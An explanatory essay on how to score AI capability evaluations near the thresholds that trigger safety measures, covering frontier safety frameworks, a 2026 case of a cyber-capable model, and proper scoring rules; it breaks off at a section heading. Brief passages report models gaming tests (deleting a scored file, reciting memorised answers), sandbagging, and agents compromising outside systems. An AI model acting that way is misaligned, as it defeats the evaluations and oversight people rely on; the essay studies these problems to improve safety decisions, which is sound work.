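# How to weight evaluation errors near the thresholds that trigger AI safety measures

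## Capability thresholds and the errors that can change a decision

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, at what level of each it will act, and what it will do then. Those levels are called capability thresholds, and they typically concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a policy. California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines for breaking it, and companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give one to the EU's AI Office.

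A safety framework requires action when a model reaches a capability threshold, so the harm from a measurement error depends on where the error falls relative to that threshold. Suppose a company rates some capability from 0 to 100 and has promised to add safeguards at 60. If an evaluation scores a model at 45 when its true level is 20, the 25-point error doesn't change what the company does. But if it scores a model at 58 when the true level is 62, a four-point error leads the company to release the model without the promised safeguards. People disagree about how much more the four-point error should count in judging the evaluation.

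### From a threat to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company applied it to a borderline model in August and September 2026. The framework tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, OpenAI keeps a threat model that describes how the capability could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI derives two thresholds from each threat model. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing route to severe harm, while a "Critical" model would open a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") across many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention.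 It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

That definition can't be tested directly, so OpenAI runs automated tasks that approximate the capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence. It considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no single score determines its conclusion. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. A finding of High requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys the model, and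 a finding of Critical also requires them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. It had not yet concluded that Astra had crossed that threshold, but it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules and monitored every agentic use of it for risky behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent, severe vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process.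 In expert-led assessments, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Two days later, it released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

Other developers' frameworks have the same structure. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" and places "alert thresholds" ahead of them to preserve a safety buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with the company's planned mitigations and with recommendations for the whole industry. One clause of its threshold for automated research depends on a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

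Capability thresholds vary considerably in precision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start from the decision, analyze the threat to identify the capability that matters most, and then set a threshold on which experts looking at the results would agree. In its worked example, software developers attack infrastructure from the inside, and the threshold is an AI system whose code spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. OpenAI's threshold, by contrast, refers to "many" hardened systems. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company earned even 25% of the available marks for defining how much risk it would tolerate. When a threshold is this loose, two careful assessors can agree on every test result but disagree about whether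 the model has crossed it, and better measurement cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Noise, weak elicitation and poor proxies

Even with a sharp threshold, a test can give the wrong result because of sampling noise, under-elicitation, or tasks that poorly match the capability. These errors behave differently, which matters when deciding how to penalise them.

Sampling noise arises because a test contains a limited number of tasks, and a model may do better or worse on those than it would on all tasks of that kind. If its true pass rate is r and the test has n independent tasks, the typical error in the measured rate is √(r(1 − r)/n). Noise of a given size is more likely to change a decision when the true pass rate is close to the threshold. For example, suppose the indicative threshold is 60% (an invented figure) and the test has 20 tasks, the size of OpenAI's V8 set. For a model with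 a true pass rate of 50%, the typical error is 11 percentage points, and the model will reach the threshold by luck about one time in four. With 400 tasks, that chance drops below one in 10,000. For a model with a true pass rate of 10%, 20 tasks are plenty, since it will practically never pass the 12 needed to reach the threshold.

Evaluators can reduce the effect of luck in task selection by adding new tasks. Rerunning the same 20 tasks averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't change which 20 the evaluators happened to pick. Gekker and colleagues therefore want suites with enough similar, overlapping evaluations that a reader can dismiss the possibility that a model just got "lucky/unlucky".

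Under-elicitation mostly makes a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in steps) and fine-tuning that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do, and the shortfall when they do it badly is called the elicitation gap. Running ten times as many tasks with the same poor scaffold would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, using its highest settings, the best scaffolds it has and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. A model might also perform differently under test than in real conditions, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI proposes finding a way to elicit the capability that overcomes the problem, or else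 assuming a conservative upper bound.

For misuse, Google assumes that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than its own assessors do. But for AI research, it doesn't expect any outside group to try significantly harder than Google itself, so it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

The third problem is a mismatch between the proxy tasks and the threshold, which can push a score either way. Gekker and colleagues collect examples from cybersecurity and neighbouring fields. One model "solved" a hacking challenge by printing a command and its expected output, including the correct answer, without touching the file it was supposed to examine. It had evidently seen the challenge in training. Another model, given a debugging task that scored its output against the contents of a file, deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect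 score. Both results overstate capability, but scores can also understate it. For safety, evaluators often cut off internet access, which real attackers have. Pass/fail grading also gives zero to a model that completes 90% of an attack and fails at the last step, although a human accomplice might need only that 90%.

ExploitBench shows that a test can differ greatly from a threshold without anyone having made a mistake. It tests exploits for known vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns unknown ones, so even a perfect score on any number of tasks would not establish that a model had reached the threshold. The V8 set addressed the concern about memorised answers, but only the zero-days and the attacks on hardened systems came close to what the threshold describes.

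An ordinary error bar reflects only one of the three errors, sampling noise. A test result can therefore have a narrow error bar and still put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Two scales: how capable, and how sure

The capability threshold, T, is a point on a capability scale, such as a pass rate, a number of vulnerabilities, or a speed-up in research. Because of the errors above, an assessor rarely knows whether a model has reached T. The assessor can instead give a probability, p, that it has, and the company must decide how high p has to be before it acts. That level is the action cutoff, p*, which is a point on the probability scale. T and p* are easy to confuse because people loosely call both of them thresholds.

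The value of p* follows from what each mistake costs. A false alarm means acting on a model that has not reached T; call its cost C_FA. A missed crossing means failing to act on a model that has reached T; call its cost C_MC. Count only what the wrong choice adds to the cost of the right one, so that correct decisions score zero:

| | Model has reached T | Model has not reached T |
|---|---|---|
| Company acts | 0 | C_FA |
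| Company does not act | C_MC | 0 |

If the probability of a crossing is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_MC. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_MC.

Collecting the terms in p gives C_FA < p × (C_FA + C_MC), so the company should act when p exceeds

p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_MC).

The value of p* depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If the mistakes are equally bad, p* is 0.5. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/20, or 0.05. At a probability of 0.04, waiting is then slightly better than acting (an expected harm of 0.76 against 0.96, in units of one false alarm), and at 0.10 it is much worse (1.90 against 0.90).

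The best estimate of a model's capability can therefore be below T even when the company should act. Suppose T is 60 and an assessor's beliefs about the model form a bell curve centred on 50. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance that the model has reached T is 16%, which is over a cutoff of 5%, so the company should act. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance is about 2%, and the company should wait.

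The hard part is estimating the harm from each kind of error. A company can at least measure some effects of false alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. (Astra was only part of the reason. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident in which its agents had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.) Stricter safeguards also interrupt legitimate users, and Gekker and colleagues add that after enough needless restrictions, people may no longer trust the evaluation when a real danger appears. The expected harm from a missed crossing is harder to estimate. It is the harm of the catastrophe in the threat model multiplied by the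 probability that the missing safeguards would have prevented it. This is smaller than the full harm of the catastrophe because many missed crossings would lead to no catastrophe.

OpenAI's framework doesn't quantify how bad either mistake would be, so it states no p*. On 7 August, however, OpenAI acted because it "cannot rule out" a crossing, which suggests a low cutoff. The steps it took that day were also more limited than the full set of safeguards it had in place by the release. A less burdensome action has a smaller C_FA and hence, if it averts as much harm, a lower p*. A real framework therefore has several cutoffs, rather than the simple formula's one, because it includes partial measures and the option of asking for another study.

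### Rewarding an honest probability

All of this relies on assessors reporting the probability they actually believe. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened, and in the convention used here lower scores are better. Code the outcome y as 1 if the model had reached T and 0 if it had not. The Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − y)².

A forecast of 0.10 scores 0.01 if there was no crossing and 0.81 if there was.

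A scoring rule is proper if no report gives an assessor a better expected score than the assessor's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. (A rule that gave everyone the same score would be proper, and useless.) The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines. Let q be what the assessor believes and p what the assessor reports. By the assessor's own lights the outcome is 1 with probability q, so the expected score is

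q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The assessor cannot change the final term, q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the matter is. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the assessor does best only by reporting honestly.

Seemingly reasonable rules can fail this test. Suppose a company graded its assessors on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. An assessor who believes the probability of a crossing is q and reports p would have an expected score of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. If q is 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is lowest at p = 0, so the assessor would do best to report that a crossing is impossible. With an action cutoff of 0.05, the company would then do nothing, although an honest report of 0.10 would have led it to act.

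An assessor's forecast is the simplest thing to grade in this way. A test suite usually estimates the model's capability level instead, and a grader can compare that estimate with the findings of a later, more thorough study. If the suite also assigns probabilities to a range of plausible levels, the grader can calculate the probability that the model exceeds T and score that. Graders can also assess safety classifiers, which are models that score prompts or outputs for harm so that a company can block or review anything above a cutoff. OpenAI runs related detectors on every token its monitored models produce and sends anything suspicious to slower, more expensive checks. Classifiers are far easier to grade than forecasts about whole models because people can label thousands of examples, whereas a developer may face only a few threshold decisions a year.

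Grading also requires knowing the outcome y, which is difficult for capability thresholds. In Astra's case, the closest available substitute is OpenAI's verdict of 1 September, but OpenAI also made the assessment in question. When a model's scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, and a missed crossing could then go unnoticed until someone investigates further.

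Even when outcomes are available and assessors are honest, the Brier score penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they change a decision, which troubles people who care about decisions. An assessor who says 0.02 but should have said 0.10 receives an average extra penalty of 0.0064, as does one who says 0.50 but should have said 0.58. With p* at 0.05, the first error leaves a model without safeguards when it has a 10% chance of being dangerous, while the second doesn't change what the company does.

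## The case for giving more weight to capability levels near the threshold

An obvious way to make a grade reflect decisions is to multiply the penalty whenever the model turns out to have reached the capability threshold. Suppose a company makes crossings count ten times as much. An assessor who reports p then receives a penalty of 10(1 − p)² if the model has reached T, and p² if it has not. If the assessor believes that the chance of a crossing is 10%, the expected penalty is

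0.1 × 10(1 − p)² + 0.9 × p² = (1 − p)² + 0.9p².

This is lowest at p = 10/19, or about 53%, where the expected penalty is 0.47, compared with 0.82 for the honest report of 10%. More generally, if crossings count k times as much and the assessor believes the probability is q, the report with the lowest expected penalty is kq/(kq + 1 − q). With k = 10, an assessor who puts the chance at 1% would report 9%, and a company with an action cutoff of 5% would impose safeguards that an honest report would not have triggered.

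The company could try to reverse the inflation with the same formula, but that works only if every assessor inflates by exactly this amount. If an assessor honestly reports 53%, the company will read it as 10%.

Another scheme ties the weight to the assessor's estimate, so that estimates close to T face larger penalties. Suppose the same company, which rates a capability from 0 to 100 and acts at 60, grades each estimate by its squared distance from the true level and multiplies the penalty by ten for estimates between 55 and 65. If an assessor believes the level is around 58, with a standard deviation of 4, the average penalty for reporting 58 is 10 × 4² = 160. Reporting 54 adds a deliberate error of four points but avoids the multiplier, so the average penalty is only 4² + 4² = 32. Assessors would learn to avoid giving estimates between 55 and 65, where the company most needs accurate ones.

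### Judging assessors only on the crossings

People often apply an extreme version of the outcome weight without meaning to, by looking at forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that always predicting calamity then becomes a worthwhile strategy. One of its examples is the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public, and the country's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

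Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything about each outcome that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" knew just as much but added 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the outcomes, to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster. The same reversal occurred when both forecasters gave full probability distributions.

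The reversal depends on the outcomes being hard to predict. When the forecasters could foresee most of the variation, the perfect forecaster ranked first even on the extreme cases. Models close to a capability threshold are hard to classify almost by definition, so an inquiry into a missed crossing is prone to this error. If it considers only which assessors had warned of the crossing, it will favour assessors who always give warnings.

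Sorting cases by the forecast, rather than by the outcome, is safe for checking calibration. A company can collect every forecast of 5% and check whether about 5% of those models had reached T. Lerch and colleagues endorse this kind of check. The trouble in the example of the 54-point report came from using the estimate to set the size of the penalty.

### A fixed weight for each capability level

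Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed a way to emphasise part of a scale while keeping the score proper. They proposed it to replace an earlier weighted test that forecasters could game.

Their method requires a forecast for the whole scale. For every capability level z, the assessor gives a probability F(z) that the model is at or below z. Suppose a later, more thorough study puts the model's level at y. Write 1{y ≤ z} for a quantity that is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Then (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² is the Brier score for one yes-or-no question, whether the model is at or below z. (Asking whether it is above z gives the same score.) Adding up these Brier scores over all levels gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Gneiting and Ranjan multiply each one by a weight w(z) before adding:

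threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The weights can't be negative, and the grader fixes them before seeing any forecasts or outcomes.

The proof that this score is proper builds on the earlier proof for the Brier score. Let G(z) be the probability the assessor actually assigns to the model's capability level being at or below z, and let F(z) be the probability the assessor reports.

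1. At a single level z, the assessor expects a Brier score of (F(z) − G(z))² + G(z)(1 − G(z)).
2. Multiplying by w(z) multiplies both terms by the same number, because w(z) stays the same whatever the assessor reports and whatever the later study finds. (The tenfold penalty for crossings fails here, since its weight changes with the outcome.)
3. Adding up over all levels gives an expected score of ∫ w(z)(F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ w(z)G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.
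4. The assessor can't change the second integral. The first is never negative, and it is zero when F equals G. So no report does better than the honest one.

(The argument needs the second integral to be finite, which it is for ordinary weights on a scale with a top and a bottom.)

The score is strictly proper if w is positive across the whole scale, because any difference between F and G then makes the first integral positive. If w is zero over some range, misreporting the probabilities there doesn't change the assessor's score, so the score is still proper, but not strictly.

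Another repair keeps the weight on outcomes but first restricts the forecast to the region of interest. If that region is everything above T, the grader looks only at models that have crossed T, and only at how the assessor spread probability among the levels above it. This score is proper, but it ignores the predicted chance of being in the region at all, as *Weighted scoring rules*, from the documentation for the scoringrules software package, explains. An assessor who gave a 1% chance of a crossing could therefore score as well as one who gave 90%, so the method is unsuitable for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

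### Choosing the weights

The proof works for any non-negative w, so a company has to choose the weights on other grounds. The scoringrules documentation gives no general guidance because the choice depends heavily on the application. Three options are natural for a capability threshold.

A step weight is 1 at T and above, and 0 below. It suits a company that cares how far past the threshold a model has gone, for example because it has a second, higher threshold, as OpenAI does with Critical above High. However, Lerch and colleagues note that a step weight can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below the step. Suppose two assessors agree about every level from 60 upwards, but one thinks the model is most likely at 20 and the other thinks 55. They will receive the same score whatever the model's true level, even though a model at 55 may be one upgrade away from the threshold.

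A bell-shaped weight follows a normal curve centered on T, with a width s that the company chooses. Because the weight is positive everywhere, the score is strictly proper. The weight also counts errors just below T as well as those just above it. If s is very large, the weights are nearly equal over the whole scale.

As s shrinks towards zero, all the weight concentrates at T and the integral reduces to (F(T) − 1{y ≤ T})², which is the Brier score for predicting whether y crosses the threshold. The ordinary CRPS and the Brier score at T are therefore the two extremes of a single family of scores.

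Putting all the weight at T lets assessors supply only one number, but it treats a model slightly above the threshold like one far beyond it. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that this can reverse a comparison of language models as forecasters. On yes-or-no questions, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. On matching questions about quantities, scored with the CRPS, the correlation at a long horizon was −0.42. The positive relationship returned when the researchers converted the numerical forecasts into single-threshold Brier scores, so the question format didn't explain the difference. The errors that hurt the more capable models' scores were in the upper tail, beyond the threshold. If a safety team cares whether a model is far more dangerous than T, it should keep some weight above T.

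A framework with several thresholds can use a weight that peaks near each one, and one with a safety buffer can put extra weight on the levels in the buffer. Google's alert thresholds would be a natural place for extra weight.

Whatever shape w takes, the company has to settle it early. Gekker and colleagues argue that evaluators should agree on capability thresholds when they design an evaluation rather than debate them while it is under way. The same reasoning applies to w. A manager who chooses the weights after seeing the results can often choose which assessor wins, and an assessor who expects this no longer has a reason to trust that honesty will be rewarded.

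### Stretching the scale near the threshold

Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, showed that the threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS on a distorted scale. They use a "chaining function", v, which rises between any two levels by the total weight that lies between them. Where the weight is large, v stretches the scale, and where the weight is small, v compresses it. The grader applies v to both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculates the ordinary CRPS:

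threshold-weighted CRPS = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the assessor's forecast, and E is the average over those draws. The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome on the new scale. The second gives credit for stated uncertainty, so an unsure assessor gains nothing by pretending to be precise.

This version is easy to compute. If an assessor supplies M equally likely values x₁, …, x_M, for instance from resampling the test tasks, the score is

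(1/M) Σ |v(xᵢ) − v(y)| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |v(xᵢ) − v(xⱼ)|.

Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, lists chaining functions for common weights. The main ones for a capability threshold are:

| Weight | Chaining function v(z) | Strictly proper for the whole forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | z | Yes |
| Step at T | The larger of z and T | No |
| Bell around T, width s | Φ((z − T)/s), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | Yes |
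| All at T | 0 below T, 1 above | No |

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The last column follows from Allen and colleagues' theorem that the weighted score is strictly proper if and only if v gives every level a different value. The step weight fails this condition because v moves every level below T to T.

The distorted scale can be used to compare the two errors from the earlier example, where T is 60. One is an estimate of 45 for a model truly at 20, and the other is an estimate of 58 for a model truly at 62. If each estimate is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between estimate and truth, so equal weights give penalties of 25 and 4. With a bell of width 5, the penalties are 0.0013 and 0.31, so the smaller error is penalized about 230 times as much. With a bell of width 20, they are 0.20 and 0.08, and the larger error is again worse. Deciding that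 errors near the threshold should count for more therefore leaves most of the weighting undecided until the company specifies how near.

(Plain distance was a bad way to grade a probability, but it works for a single best guess about a level. The assessor does best to report the median of the range of possible levels, and this remains true on the stretched scale.)

An estimate of 62 for a model truly at 58 also receives a penalty of 0.31. Allen and colleagues show that, for scores of this kind, swapping a single-number forecast with the outcome never changes the penalty. So the threshold-weighted CRPS can give more weight to errors around T, but it can't penalize a missed crossing more than a false alarm of the same size. A company that wants to do that must weight errors by how bad each wrong action would be.

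A company might also give equal weight to all levels within a range, such as 55 to 65, and no weight to levels outside it. The chaining function then leaves levels inside the range unchanged, moves lower levels to 55 and moves higher levels to 65. Allen and colleagues point out that the score still depends on how an assessor divides the probability outside the range between lower and higher levels. Statisticians who want a score to depend only on the forecast inside the range may consider this a defect, and *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* provides an alternative. For a capability threshold it is an advantage, because the company should make opposite decisions about a model below 55 and a model above 65.

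### An example in which the weights change the winner

Suppose we measure the capability by how many times faster a model makes AI research, and the threshold T is 2. Two assessors, A and B, each estimate the chance that the model exceeds each of three levels. A later study finds that the true figure is 2.2.

| Level | A's forecast | B's forecast | Exceeded? | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
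| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.0900 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | No | 0.0100 | 0.1225 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.1725 and B scores 0.275, so A wins. With weights of 1, 4 and 1, A scores 0.6525 and B scores 0.545, so B wins. B overtakes A when the weight on the middle level exceeds about 2.5, because B was better at judging whether the model had reached T, while A's advantage was in ruling out the extremes.

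Neither assessor could have improved their expected score under either set of weights by reporting something they didn't believe. The weights still matter because real assessors are imperfect. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A company has to choose among imperfect assessors or test suites, and it uses the weights to specify which imperfections it can accept.

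Weights can also affect where assessors spend their effort. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1971 that a scoring rule should encourage people to "work hardest at what the questioner most wants to know" (quoted in the scoringrules documentation). If all capability levels have equal weight, an assessor with a limited budget might reasonably spend it finding out whether a weak model is at 20 or 45. With weights in a narrow bell around 60, that work would barely improve the assessor's score, and the assessor would do better to study models that might be at 58 or 62.

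This is the best argument for weighting, but the example also shows a gap in it. If the company's action cutoff is 5%, it will act on either assessor's forecast, since 0.60 and 0.70 are both far above the cutoff. B's better score at T reflects a better forecast, but the company makes the same decision either way. The weight w gives more weight to important capability levels, but not to the probabilities at which a company would change its decision.

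### Results from weather forecasting

Meteorologists have tested these scores on far more data than AI developers have. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of 2022 temperatures over the world's land areas. They compared two AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with an ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of physics-based simulations run from slightly different starting points. They also included a version of the ensemble with a standard statistical correction. For each place, month and hour, they took thresholds from the climate of 1979–2017, ranging from the 90th percentile to the record high, so the 2022 outcomes could not influence the thresholds.

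The table gives each system's improvement over the raw ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The last column gives the share of record-breaking temperatures, across all the lead times studied, that were higher than every forecast in the set.

| System | Improvement in ordinary CRPS | Improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 | 25% | 22–24% | 9–17% |
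| WeatherGen | 17% | 16–20% | 11–21% |
| Corrected ensemble | 14% | 11–12% | 9–16% |
| Raw ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |

Weighting didn't change the order of the systems, but it widened WeatherGen's lead over the corrected ensemble. The last column contains a real example of the forecaster's dilemma. On the records that happened, the corrected ensemble looks as good as the AI models, partly because it predicted too many records. Records occurred only 72% as often as its probabilities implied. The threshold-weighted CRPS also penalises the probability given to records that never happened, and on that measure the corrected ensemble scores worse than the AI models.

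The same mistake may explain why some earlier studies concluded that physics-based models are better at forecasting extremes. Those studies compared single forecasts on occasions when a record was broken. An AI model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so it tends to underestimate the extremes that occur. A single physics simulation doesn't average. Wessel and colleagues found that, when records were broken, the European centre's single high-resolution run was above the average of its own ensemble more than 80% of the time. That gave it smaller errors on those days without making it a better forecast overall.

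In other weather studies, the weights did affect the result. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, compared GraphCast, an AI model, with HRRR, a detailed physics-based model, on rainfall at weather stations across the contiguous United States. They used 973 model runs over 32 months, and treated the forecast values in the area around each station as a set of possible outcomes. Over areas of similar size, HRRR did better at every lead time when all amounts of rain counted equally, but only at short lead times when the score was limited to amounts above the local 99th percentile. This is partly because light rain is so common that it dominates an unweighted score.

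By contrast, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, found that moving the threshold made little difference to the ranking of four weather models. They converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities using its past errors on the same data, then scored forecasts from 702 start times at 29,040 points around the globe. Weighting matters when one system is stronger near the threshold and another is stronger elsewhere, and nobody can know in advance whether that is true of two capability assessments.

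Two differences make the weather results hard to carry over to AI. Biegert and colleagues had about 20 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each weather variable and lead time, whereas a developer has a handful of models near a threshold. Weather services also have a fairly good record of past temperatures. Even so, *Beyond the record* (2026) found that the ranking of models can depend on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. For record-breaking heat and cold in 2020, three AI models had smaller errors than the European physics model under one reconstruction and larger errors under another. For AI capabilities, the "true" level comes from a later study with its own elicitation gap, so a score that concentrates on a narrow band around T could be especially sensitive to errors in that study.

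### Use in AI safety frameworks

No AI developer's safety framework appears to grade its assessments with a threshold-weighted score, but the frameworks do contain some of what such a score would need. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes to map each capability threshold for misuse to a measurable score on a set of tasks, and to time its preparations using forecasts of when models will reach the threshold. A company that makes such forecasts could ask for the probability that its next model will exceed each of several scores, publish a weight for each score, and grade the forecasts when the model arrives.

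A company can't apply the weights until its assessors write down a probability for each of several capability levels, and those probabilities are most of what is missing. Readers can't tell from a verdict by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group whether the group was 51% or 99% sure. Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI's framework gives minimal detail on how the company determines the probability and severity of the harms in its threat models.

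## The case for weighting by the cost of the wrong action

The threshold-weighted CRPS puts weights on capability levels. Another approach is to score only predictions of whether the model has reached T and put the weights on the probability scale, so that the penalty for an error reflects how bad the resulting wrong action is.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed crossing costs 19, so the action cutoff, p*, is 0.05. If an assessor says 4% when the true probability of a crossing is 8%, the company waits, at an expected cost of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52. Acting would have had an expected cost of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, so the error adds 0.60. If the assessor says 40% when the true probability is 60%, the company acts, as it would have done on the correct figure, and the error adds nothing. Yet the Brier score's extra penalty for the second error is 0.04, 25 times the 0.0016 for the first.

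The company could instead penalize assessors for its own mistakes: 19 points if it waits and the model has reached T, 1 point if it acts and the model has not, and nothing otherwise. Unlike the scheme that multiplies the penalty for crossings, this one does not reward inflated reports, because the ratio of 19 to 1 also sets the company's cutoff for acting. The company takes whichever action has the lower expected penalty under the reported probability, so an honest report leads to the action that the assessor also believes has the lower expected penalty. No other report can do better, which makes the penalty a proper score.

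*ECUAS$_n$* (2026) proves the same for any table of costs and any number of actions, so the result also covers the partial measures in safety frameworks. Suppose the company can also monitor the model, which costs 0.2 if the model is harmless and prevents half the harm if it is not. The company should then wait below a probability of 2.1%, monitor between 2.1% and 7.8%, and impose full safeguards above 7.8%. Scoring the assessor by the resulting cost is still proper.

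However, such a penalty isn't strictly proper. With a single cutoff of 5%, an assessor who believes the probability is 8% loses nothing by reporting 6% or 99%. If safeguards later become cheaper or a new threat raises the stakes, the cutoff moves and the company's old forecasts may be useless.

### Every proper score is a sum of decision costs

The remedy is to charge for mistakes at many cutoffs at once. Rescale the costs so that they add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c, a missed crossing costs 1 − c, and the action cutoff is c. For a forecast p and an outcome y, the cost of the resulting action is

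ℓ_c(p, y) = c if p > c and y = 0; 1 − c if p ≤ c and y = 1; and 0 otherwise.

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these costs:

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ w(c) ℓ_c(p, y) dc.

In *Weighted Brier Score*, Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) describe this "Schervish representation" as covering any proper score that gives a perfect forecast zero. The weights w(c) can't be negative, and the score is strictly proper if and only if they are positive almost everywhere between 0 and 1. So anyone who uses a proper score has taken a position on how much each cutoff matters, even if they didn't mean to.

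The Brier score gives every cutoff a weight of 2. If the model has crossed the threshold, a forecast of p leads to a mistake at every cutoff c between p and 1, and the total penalty is ∫ 2(1 − c) dc over that range, which is (1 − p)². If the model has not crossed, the mistakes are at cutoffs below p, and the penalty is p². The log score is −ln p after a crossing and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. Its weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is smallest at c = 0.5 and grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

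The representation also gives the extra penalty for reporting p when the true probability is q. The misreport changes the action only at cutoffs c between p and q, and at each of those it adds |q − c| to the expected loss. The total extra penalty is therefore the sum of w(c) × |q − c| over those cutoffs. With a weight of 2 at every cutoff, this equals the squared error, (p − q)².

The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, so 90% of its weight falls on cutoffs above 10%, where a missed crossing is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Half of the total weight falls on cutoffs above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed crossing. Few people who worry about catastrophic misuse would choose those weights deliberately.

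*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) calls the weights behind both the Brier and the log score "pathological". It objects that the log score rewards performance at extreme cutoffs, where one kind of error does almost no harm and a trivial policy is good enough. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra weight at the extremes may be desirable when one type of error is far worse than the other. The log score weights both extremes equally. For dangerous capabilities, the second paper's argument supports the extra weight near 0, where cutoffs are realistic. The first paper's objection applies near 1, where a cutoff would imply that a needless safeguard was far worse than a catastrophe.

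### Moving the weight to a chosen cutoff

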